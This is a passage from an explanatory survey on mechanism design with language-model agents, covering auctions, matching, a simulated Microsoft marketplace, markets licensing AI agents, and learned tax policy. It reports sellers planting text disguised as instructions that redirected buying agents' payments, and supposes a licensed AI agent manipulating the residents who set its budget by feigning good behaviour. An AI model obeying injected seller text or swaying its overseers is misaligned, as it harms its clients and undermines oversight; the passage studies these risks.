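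In the general version, the other agents split the compensation between them, so it doesn't add to the mechanism's deficit. Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen possibilities do not by themselves excuse cost overruns. But an agent may regret taking part when it learns that it must pay for someone else's idea. An agent that suspects there are things it hasn't thought of may therefore refuse to join, even though it can't estimate how much it would have to pay.

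## Sealed bids and rising prices with language-model bidders

Students misreport their preferences to Course Match even when they have no reason to lie, and bidders make similar mistakes in auctions where they know exactly what the item is worth to them. People bid much more accurately in rising-price auctions than in sealed second-price auctions, and recent experiments suggest that many language models do too. The two auctions are equivalent under the revelation principle, because honest bidding leads to the same winner and price in both.

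### Obvious strategy-proofness

The economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in 2017. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, whenever an agent could depart from its honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a sealed second-price auction that fails this test. An item is worth $3.50 to a bidder, bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, and nobody wins if the highest bid is tied. The best bid is $4, the lowest above the bidder's value. The table compares this bid with a bid of $7.

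| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $4 | Gain from bidding $7 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| $1 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $2 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $3 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $4 | 0 | −$0.50 |
| $5 | 0 | −$1.50 |
| $6 | 0 | −$2.50 |
| $7 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, bidding $4 does at least as well as bidding $7. But the worst result of bidding $4 is no gain, while the best result of bidding $7 is a gain of $3.50. A bidder who compares only these two results could prefer $7, so the auction isn't obviously strategy-proof.

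Now suppose the price rises from zero and has reached $2. A bidder who leaves now gains 0, while one who stays and plans to leave before the price exceeds $3.50 gains at least 0. Once the price has passed $3.50, leaving brings 0 and staying can't bring more. The bidder can therefore decide at each price without considering what the rivals might do.

Li found in experiments that people bid more accurately in a rising-price auction than in a sealed-bid one, but his explanation, that the rising-price auction is obviously strategy-proof, may account for little of the difference. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch added a version in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising price determine the outcome. This version isn't obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the gap between the sealed auction and a rising-price auction in which bidders see their rivals leave.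 Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40% of the gap, and deciding step by step for only 12%, which was not statistically significant.

Zhang suggests that the rising price helps by drawing attention to small changes in a bid. Bidding $5 instead of $4 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is $4, and then the bidder wins at a loss. By repeating this comparison, a bidder can get from any bid to the best one. People may also have learned from seeing the results of earlier auctions.

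Obvious strategy-proofness doesn't capture everything that makes a game easy. If White has a winning strategy in chess, following it guarantees the best possible result. Chess is then obviously strategy-proof for White, even though the strategy is extremely hard to find.

### Language models and people in the same auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran auctions with three bidders, all using the same model. Each bidder's prompt contained the rules, its value, and an instruction to maximize expected profit. In some auctions, the values were independent and between $0 and $49. In others, each value was the sum of a shared amount up to $29 and a private amount up to $20, so the values were related.

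The table shows the average distance between actual bids and the bids that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from summary statistics in older studies, so these figures are approximate. A dash means there were fewer than 30 usable bids.

| Auction | Humans | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
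|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Sealed second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Sealed second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Rising price, exits visible, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Rising price, exits hidden, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made larger errors in the same auction formats as people did. Their errors were largest in first-price auctions, and were smaller with rising prices than with sealed bids wherever there were enough data to compare the two. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, bid further from the recommended amount than the other models in every format, and did worse in second-price than in first-price auctions.

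The models' errors often went in a different direction from people's. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of people's untruthful bids are too high, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. A seller who used GPT-4o to predict human behaviour would therefore underestimate revenue, even if the model correctly predicted which format was harder.

GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly in the sealed auctions. It never completed a rising-price auction, because it output the best strategy instead of a response at each price.

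The researchers also tried describing a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would leave a rising-price auction. This reduced GPT-4o's average error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. The benefit for Claude was doubtful, since the share of its bids within 2% of its value fell from 28% to 7%.

The auction format affects when models bid as well as how much. In a simplified version of eBay, GPT-4o bidders could raise their maximum bid several times. With a fixed closing time, the winner placed its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids extended the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. Economists observed the same contrast between eBay and early Amazon auctions, where late bids extended the closing time.

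### Changing the question or the explanation

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) examined which changes help a model bid honestly. Each auction again had three bidders, with independent whole-dollar values from $0 to $49. In the rising-price version, the price rose in 50-cent steps, and each bidder decided whether to stay without learning who had left. The table shows the average difference between bids and true values, with negative numbers for bids that were too low.

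| Model | Sealed second-price | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

High and low bids cancel out in these averages, which hides some errors. Claude's sealed bids missed its value by about $2 on average. The rising price also eliminated most of the very large errors. Since bidders couldn't see their rivals leave, the improvement must have come from the questions, unlike much of the improvement that Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found in people.

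The models wrote a short plan before each sealed bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of auctions in which the winner paid the third-highest bid, so its plans barely changed with the payment rule.

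Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed format and changed the instructions. The distances here count high and low bids equally.

| Change to the instructions | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Describe what happens if you win and if you lose | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Ask for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
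| Ask what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tell the model to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Explaining a useful fact helped, but asking for more reasoning generally didn't. Asking models to consider worst cases raised the share of plans that mentioned them from 2% to 43%, with no clear effect on bids. The two helpful explanations improved bids without making the models more likely to state the payment rule correctly in their plans. A designer therefore has to check the bids rather than rely on what a model writes about them. With only four models, the evidence for the two explanations is weaker than the averages suggest, and it falls just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of changes tested.

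The researchers also tested deferred acceptance, a strategy-proof method for assigning students to schools. Students apply to schools in order of preference, each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice. When models submitted complete rankings, they put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Explaining that a rejection only sends a student to their next choice reduced this to 0.2%.

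In an obviously strategy-proof version, which asked about one school at a time, GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes, but Claude answered 8.2% of the questions incorrectly. Breaking a decision into simple questions also creates more chances for error.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly concludes from other matching experiments that strategy-proof rules mostly lead LLM agents to be honest, but that the strength of this effect depends on the model and the prompt.

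### Efficient outcomes from dishonest bids

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in 30 VCG auctions each, with one item and three agents who valued it at 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time it held that value. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. With both models, the agent who valued the item most won every auction.

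This perfect efficiency is weak evidence that the smaller model bids well, because the values were so far apart. If the second-highest value had been 85 instead of 65, a bid of 75 could have lost. If a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss of 5. An operator who checked only the allocations would have seen no difference between the models.

The negotiation test left more room for inefficient results. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good would produce a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally would produce 300, or 75% of the maximum.

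In free conversation, the two models' agreements averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum, about the same as an equal split. A fixed format for offers, and software that rejected messages that broke the format's rules, raised the averages to 78% for Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for Llama 4 Scout. The software checks whether an offer is valid, but not whether it reflects what the agent wants.

### A claim that VCG fails when preferences depend on the prompt

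An agent may value the same outcome differently when its instructions change. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), presents a theorem that VCG fails for such agents. The theorem assumes at least two agents, one of which ranks two outcomes in opposite orders under two permitted prompts. The proof can choose any values for the other agents. Guo concludes that, for any payment scheme, some set of prompts gives at least one agent a reason to lie.

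The agent in the proof has one of two prompts but reports the values it would have had under the other. Suppose several teams must choose a day to shut down a shared server. One team's agent values a shutdown on Saturday at 10 and on Sunday at 4 under its actual prompt. Under the other prompt, it would value Saturday at 4 and Sunday at 12. The other teams together value Saturday at 8 and Sunday at 1.

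| Agent's report | Day chosen | VCG payment | Gain with VCG payment | Gain with Guo's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its actual values | Saturday | 8 − 8 = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Its values under the other prompt | Sunday | 8 − 1 = 7 | 4 − 7 = −3 | 4 + 7 = 11 |

The lie leaves the other teams 7 worse off, so VCG charges the agent 7. Guo's payment formula has the opposite sign, so it pays the agent 7 instead. The lie in the proof is profitable only because of this error.

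The theorem is false once the sign is corrected. VCG makes honesty best for every possible set of values, including values produced by a prompt. Guo assumes that the agent knows its values under its actual prompt, which is all the usual argument for honesty requires.

Guo instead recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, because they require agents to plan only a step or two ahead. These would not solve the problem if a prompt changed during the auction. In Guo's analysis, the bound on the probability that such a change reverses a choice grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and a sealed bid requires only one. With Guo's suggested limit on how much prompts can shift values, the bound is 2.5% for ten decisions and 25% for a hundred.

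### Whose preferences count

One reply to Guo is that the relevant preferences belong to the person the agent serves. On this view, a prompt that leads to the wrong values causes a reporting error but doesn't change what that person wants. But if the team in the example really prefers Saturday and its agent reports the values from the other prompt, the shutdown takes place on Sunday. Total welfare is then 5 instead of 18, and the team pays 7 for an outcome worth 4 to it. VCG gives the team an incentive to want an accurate report, but it can't ensure that the agent produces one.

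The reply also raises the question of whether clients should describe their preferences honestly to their agents. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most a client can gain by misdescribing its preferences is the payoff from the best action that any description could lead the agent to take, minus the payoff from the action the agent takes after an honest description. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when an honest description already leads to that best action.

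If an agent bids the value its client reports, the client does best to report honestly in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one, where an honest winner gains nothing. Suppose an item is worth $80 to the client and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. In a first-price auction, a client who reports $40 wins 40% of the time and gains $40 per win, or $16 on average.

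Even in a second-price auction, a client whose model tends to bid too low can gain by exaggerating to the model how much it values the item. GPT-4o's sealed bids averaged $3.30 below value, so its client might do better to overstate the value by about that much. This would correct only the average error, and the client could pay more than the item is worth to it if its provider switched to a more accurate model.

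Safety limits can create the same incentive. In the first-price example, the best bid is $40, half the client's $80 value. If a rule caps the agent's bid at 40% of the reported value, an honest report leads to a bid of $32, but a report of $100 raises it to $40. A fixed cap of $32 would remove the gain from lying, but it would also rule out the $40 bid. Dube proves that whenever a limit prevents an honest client from getting the best bid, either the client can gain by lying or no report can obtain that bid. In tests with models from five providers and a cap that Dube imposed, honest clients missed possible gains with every model.

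Appealing to the client's preferences works less well when those preferences aren't specific enough. Someone who asks an agent to find a good laptop may not know how much an extra hour of battery life is worth to them, so there may be no correct value for the agent to report. In Guo's main example, by contrast, an assistant interprets regulations for a company, its regulator and its auditors, and gives each of them different answers. Their interests differ, so a mechanism should treat them as separate participants. If the company can write the prompts for the regulator's agent, the regulator needs control of its own agent, and no payment rule can provide that.

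### Which format to choose

For models like GPT-4o and Gemma 3, the experiments support using a rising price rather than a sealed second-price auction. If a rising price is impractical, plainly telling the model that its own bid doesn't set the price it pays is an easy partial substitute.

Newer models have less to gain from a rising price. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose sealed second-price bids differed from their values by an average of only 3 cents. A rising price with 50-cent steps may also require nearly a hundred decisions from a bidder who values the item at $49.

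But the wording of the rules can still mislead some of these models. One version used the same second-price rule without the words "second-highest". A bidder's "price to win" was the highest bid by anyone else, and the winner would pay this price. With this wording, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. In many of its plans, Sonnet 5 treated the auction as first-price and correctly derived the best strategy for that format, which with three bidders is to bid two thirds of one's value.

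An auction designer often can't choose the bidders' models. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a platform hosting other companies' bidding agents may be able to read their reasoning but can't replace them. The platform should test the exact wording of its rules on the models its customers use, and retest when those models change. It may also prefer a rising price for reasons unrelated to the bidders' skill, because this format makes it harder for a dishonest auctioneer to invent a rival bid and can spare bidders from working out their exact values.

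These experiments don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may be less sensitive to wording. Their near-perfect results come from auctions in which the prompt stated the bidder's exact value. Shah and colleagues tested a harder case, in which an item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win such an auction and pay too much, unless it lowers its bid to allow for this. GPT-5-mini's average error was 30% in the first-price version and 15% in the second-price version, compared with at most 1.4% in the sealed auctions where it knew its own value.

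## A simulated marketplace of language-model buyers and sellers

In the auction experiments, the auctioneer collected every bid before choosing a winner. An agent that orders dinner for a client usually has no auctioneer, so it has to find restaurants, question them, compare their offers and decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market of this kind, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. Given a good shortlist, some of the buying agents came close to the best possible result. But the buying agents usually accepted the first offer they received, and longer lists of businesses led to worse purchases.

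### How the market works

The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. In one set of experiments the businesses were Mexican restaurants, and in another they were contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent knew the request and the average price of the items, but not which businesses could meet it. A purchase went as follows:

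1. The customer's agent searches and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It sends text messages to some of them, for example to ask about parking.
3. A business's agent replies and may send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent checks its messages and accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The platform carried the messages and recorded the payments, but it didn't compare offers or make anyone wait for a deadline.

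Bansal and colleagues measured each purchase by the formula

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a dinner costs $15 on average, it is worth $30 to the customer, who gains $17 by buying it for $13. A customer who pays $11 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $11.

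Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains. Unlike welfare in the usual sense, it leaves out what the businesses earn. If a customer pays $15 instead of $13 for the same dinner, consumer welfare falls by $2, but the money has only moved to the restaurant.

### Short lists and long lists

In the "perfect search" condition, each buying agent started with the three businesses that best matched the request. Several models, including GPT-4.1, then came close to the highest possible consumer welfare. With ordinary keyword search, agents wrote their own queries and received pages of ten results. The proprietary models did worse than with perfect search, but better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu. The models could ask about amenities, which the rule ignored.

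Another experiment varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare fell for every model in the table.

| Model | Fall in consumer welfare between 3 and 100 results |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% |

The percentages for GPT-4.1 and Gemini come from rounded totals in a shorter account of the project, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*.

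A buyer that could compare offers perfectly and without effort would never do worse with a longer list, because it could ignore the additions. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted more than a hundred and still did worse than with three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the model's context and make early offers more likely to be poor.

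In a static direct mechanism, the centre uses everyone's reports to find the best outcome. In this marketplace, each buying agent has to find the best option for its own client, and the agents did this badly. The fault is in the agents, but the platform's rules can hide or expose it, since the same models did well when the search engine had already narrowed the choice. A platform that narrows the choice also gains the power to decide which businesses get any customers.

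### The advantage of answering first

Bansal and colleagues also recorded which of three proposals the agents accepted, according to the order in which they arrived.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

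They call this first-proposal bias and estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage. All these rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests small samples, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions on the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini chose each about equally often.

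Taking the first of three offers costs the customer nothing if the offers are identical, but it can cost money if prices differ. If each restaurant's price is independently and equally likely to lie anywhere between $10 and $20, the first offer averages $15 and the cheapest of the three averages $12.50. The bias towards first offers also pushes sellers to compete on speed, because a restaurant that always answers second gains almost nothing by cutting its price and does better to spend the money on faster replies.

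Arrival times don't matter in a static mechanism, because the centre waits for all the reports and considers them together. The agents in this market could have waited too, so the bias came partly from their behaviour and partly from the rules, which let an agent pay as soon as one offer arrived. A platform could instead hold all the offers for a request until a deadline and show them together in random order. Each request would become a small sealed-bid auction among sellers, a format that language models handle fairly well. However, every customer would have to wait for the deadline, and somebody would still have to judge which offers met the request.

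### Messages that influence the buyer's judgment

A bid in a VCG auction is a set of numbers, and nothing a bidder reports can change the centre's rule for using them. In the simulated market, sellers described their businesses in ordinary text, and the language model that read the text also chose between them. A seller could therefore write text intended to change how the model chose.

Bansal and colleagues tested buying agents against fake awards, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors, and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of these tactics but was vulnerable to the most aggressive fake instructions. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, fake instructions could redirect every payment to the business that used them.

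Some models resisted fake instructions, so following them is mainly a fault of the agents. But even a careful buyer can't tell from a description whether a restaurant really won an award. The platform could check such claims before publishing them.

### Newer models and real trades

Tests with newer models have had mixed results, and they varied the order of a list rather than the order in which offers arrive. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order reversed. Five small or older models chose the first hotel 88 to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to price, quality or other features, although one of them still chose the first hotel about 81% of the time.

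*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a much stronger effect of list order for two small versions of GPT-5.4 choosing between software tools. When the two listings were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. Kireyev's hotels differed in price and quality, so the two results are compatible. A model may use list order mainly to break ties, and that would still matter to sellers of similar products.

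Sellers' claims also still influence the models' choices. In *Advertising to Agents*, adding praise to a listing raised its share by about 43 points. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that signs of authority, such as the name of a famous institution, reduced the accuracy of recommendations by up to 32.5%, with the largest drop for Gemini 3 Pro.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more models would pay for a product because of such claims. They showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase that offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Some of the claims would also be useful information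 if they were true, since a buyer may reasonably pay a little more for a product that 10,000 people have chosen.

Models can learn to compare offers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, gave a selling agent three possible buyers and seven messages to divide among them. GPT-5.1, using extended reasoning, contacted nearly all the buyers, but only 38% of its deals were with the buyer with the largest budget, not much better than chance. After training on the profit from each deal, a model with 30 billion parameters reached 99.5%.

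In a second test with five buyers, the trained seller closed a deal 71% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. It still earned more overall, but many of the deals it gave up must have been worthwhile for both sides. Training an agent to serve its client better can therefore reduce total welfare, as hard bargaining between people does.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and received $100 each to spend. Their agents then negotiated without further instructions and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The software avoided rewarding speed by choosing at random which agent would act next, so the experiment doesn't show whether first-proposal bias persists in real trade.

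The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals didn't count. In two of them, it randomly assigned some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If clients can't tell that their agent is getting them worse prices, they have little reason to replace it, and competition between agents won't correct the problem.

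### What happens when everyone has an agent

It seems that an agent could avoid first-proposal bias by asking every seller for an offer. Strange Loop Canon's 2026 essay *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes what can happen when everyone has an agent that sends requests. In its simulation, customers with hidden preferences over six features look for contractors. At first, language models improved the matches, mainly because they could infer more from a customer's free-text description than a standard form could capture.

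When every customer used an agent, providers received five times as many requests. The share that got a response fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. If providers had answered the same number of requests as before, that share would have fallen only to about 10%. The figures therefore imply that they sent around four fifths fewer responses in total.

Each agent has a good reason to send another request, because doing so is little trouble for the client and may find a better match. But each request adds work for the provider and delays everyone else waiting for an answer. More diligent agents would make this worse, so the market's rules are at fault.

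The simulation's remedy was an exchange with money, where agents could show how strongly they wanted something by the price they offered. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 providers, there are a million possible pairwise conversations, but an exchange has to deal with only 2,000 agents. Prices recovered most of the lost welfare.

A simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) shows how prices can also spread out demand. On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers, depending on the run, made the same carrier their first choice. High demand pushed that carrier's price to its limit within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

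Prices are an imperfect way to match buyers and sellers in the contractor market too. As Strange Loop Canon points out, in many markets each side also has to suit the other, whereas a seller of oranges doesn't care who buys them. The owner of a historic staircase, for example, needs a carpenter who is suitable as well as affordable. Prices also favour whoever can pay the most, who may not be the person who needs the service most.

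### Equal starting budgets

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, discuss markets in which AI agents trade computing power, data and places in a queue. They propose giving each user the same amount of a special currency, which the user's agent would use to bid for shared resources. This would remove the advantage of wealth. They also propose partly separating these markets from the ordinary economy, so that a sudden crash among fast-trading agents would do less damage outside.

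The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed judging such an auction by an envy test, which it passes if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and one wants a block of computing time while the other wants a dataset. If each item sells for 60 credits, each user gets the item they want and keeps 40 credits, so neither envies the other.

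The test is harder to pass when both users want the same indivisible item, so Course Match gives students slightly unequal budgets and allows a small amount of envy.

Equal budgets also don't make the agents equally capable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more effectively or do more with what it buys. If everyone pays the same auction price, haggling matters less than it did in Project Deal, but an agent can still misjudge what its client wants. The auction may then pass the envy test when judged by the agents' valuations, even though the clients envy one another.

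People without agents would have no influence on prices, and a user with several accounts would receive several budgets. If users can buy credits with dollars, rich users can buy more, and users no longer start with equal budgets. If credits and dollars can't be exchanged, someone who needs little computing time can't trade an unused budget for something more useful. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to control the exchange between the two currencies, but it is unclear how separate the currencies should be. They also note that a fair division can produce less total welfare than the best unequal one.

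### A market inside fixed limits

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a market in which people decide whether one AI agent may keep running. The agent might, for example, allocate electricity in a city. The people it affects contribute money, or credits issued for the purpose, either to authorize it or to stop it. The agent itself can't contribute. Each side's support is

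support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the individual contributions. This formula, known as quadratic funding, gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each, so their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent contributes 36, which counts as 36. The supporters win, although they contributed only 20 in total.

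The agent may start if its support reaches a minimum level and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough for it to continue. The agent receives more computing power as the margin grows, up to a ceiling that safety evaluators set separately. No amount of support can raise the ceiling or authorize an agent that fails the safety requirements. The chips enforce the decision by running only with a signed licence that states how much computing power the agent may use.

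If the agent doesn't get permission, contributors get their money back, with a bonus for those who paid early. Chandra and colleagues prove that people who expect harm never gain by contributing to the wrong side. The same holds for people who expect to benefit, as long as their contribution and possible bonus together don't exceed what the agent is worth to them. The company that runs the agent also deposits a bond, which goes to harmed opponents if an investigation confirms the harm.

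The voting formula can approve an agent that does more harm than good. The theorem that describes when the agent gets permission uses the most a person would contribute as a measure of their expected benefit or harm. If the contributions in the example are these maximums, the agent benefits its supporters by 20 and harms its opponent by 36, so letting it run reduces welfare by 16. Chandra and colleagues accept such outcomes to limit the influence of wealth. The formula also depends on reliable identities. If the opponent posed as nine people contributing 4 each, the opposition would count as (9 × 2)² = 324 and would win easily.

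The proposal to limit agents' computing power works best when an agent's effects are reversible and grow with the computing it uses, as in a shared laboratory. Chandra and colleagues exclude weapons, general-purpose chatbots and personal assistants, so the proposal wouldn't cover the shopping agents in Microsoft's market. Even for suitable agents, the chips can prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether it harmed anyone, so people have to trust whoever investigates.

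Chandra and colleagues think the most serious problem is that the agent may influence the people who decide its budget. It could behave well while building a reputation, or persuade residents that it is more useful than it really is. The safety ceiling would still limit how much computing it could use, but below that ceiling its budget would depend on opinions it had helped to form. They have no proof that any version of the mechanism can withstand such influence.

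## Tax rules learned alongside the agents they govern

In most of the mechanisms so far, people wrote the rules and agents then adapted to them. A program can also learn the rules while the agents are still learning how to respond. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) did this for income tax in a small simulated economy, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring a higher reward. The learned taxes produced more welfare in simulation than a leading formula from economic theory, but there is no proof that the simulated workers can't manipulate them.

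### Workers, houses and seven tax rates

Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, and trade them in a continuous auction. A worker can turn one unit of each into a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins, depending on its building skill. Every action costs labour. A worker's reward is

utility = (*C*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*

where *C* is its coins after tax, *L* is its total labour, and η, a positive number, makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. Skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell. Nobody programmed these roles.

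At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets with fixed boundaries. Each rate can range from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. All workers face the same rates and receive equal shares of the revenue.

In one version, the planner maximizes the workers' utilities, with more weight on those with fewer coins. In another, it maximizes equality × productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same amount. It is calculated as

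equality = 1 − *N*/(*N* − 1) × Gini index

for *N* workers. Suppose two workers finish with 60 and 20 coins. Equality is 0.5, so the planner's score is 0.5 × 80 = 40. A tax that leaves them with 44 and 26 raises the score to 52, although they produce 10 coins less. A heavier tax that leaves each with 25 lowers it to 50.

### Why the planner doesn't ask about skill

In a static direct mechanism, each worker would report its skill, and the centre would tell it how much to work and what it would receive. To build one that reproduces an equilibrium of this economy, the centre would have to know how every type of worker behaves over a thousand steps of moving, trading and building, which nobody can calculate. Zhang and Conitzer's program for designing dynamic mechanisms needs a complete list of states and probabilities, which nobody could write down for this economy.

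The planner sees coins, materials and trades, but not the workers' skills, which they have no way to report. A conventional designer would prove that workers have no reason to lie about their skills. Zheng and colleagues instead train the workers to do as well as they can under the tax, then judge the tax by the resulting outcomes.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, argue that incentive compatibility generally doesn't apply to simulations like this. One of their reasons is that an agent's preferences are its reward function, which changes whenever the designer changes the incentives. This is unconvincing for taxes, because a tax changes what a worker earns from building a house but not the worker's skill or dislike of labour, which could serve as the worker's type. A better reason is that the equilibrium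 is difficult to calculate.

### Training against a moving target

The planner's problem has two levels:

- The planner chooses a tax policy τ to maximize welfare, *W*(τ, π\*(τ)).
- Here π\*(τ) is the workers' behaviour when each maximizes its own expected utility, given τ and what the others do.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule and followers respond. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that choosing a reward function for a learning agent is the same problem with one follower.

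Ideally, the workers would finish adapting to each candidate tax before the planner judged it, but this would take far too much computing. Although Zheng and colleagues describe an inner and an outer loop, they update the workers and the planner together after each batch of experience. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this makes training unstable because each side's learning problem changes whenever the other side learns.

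In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the planner set high taxes early in training, which made incomes almost equal. Its score rose at once, because the workers hadn't yet learned that work no longer paid. Productivity then collapsed and recovered only after the planner found lower rates.

Zheng and colleagues used several methods to stabilize training:

1. The workers first train for 50 million steps without taxes, while the cost of labour rises gradually. If labour is expensive from the start, unskilled beginners learn to do nothing.
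2. Training continues for a billion steps with taxes. The highest permitted rate rises gradually, for the same reason.
3. The planner's rates are almost random at first, so the workers learn to respond to many different taxes before the planner starts to optimize. When the researchers reduced this randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

The planner's score still swung widely early in training, but repeated runs in the same setting ended with similar taxes.

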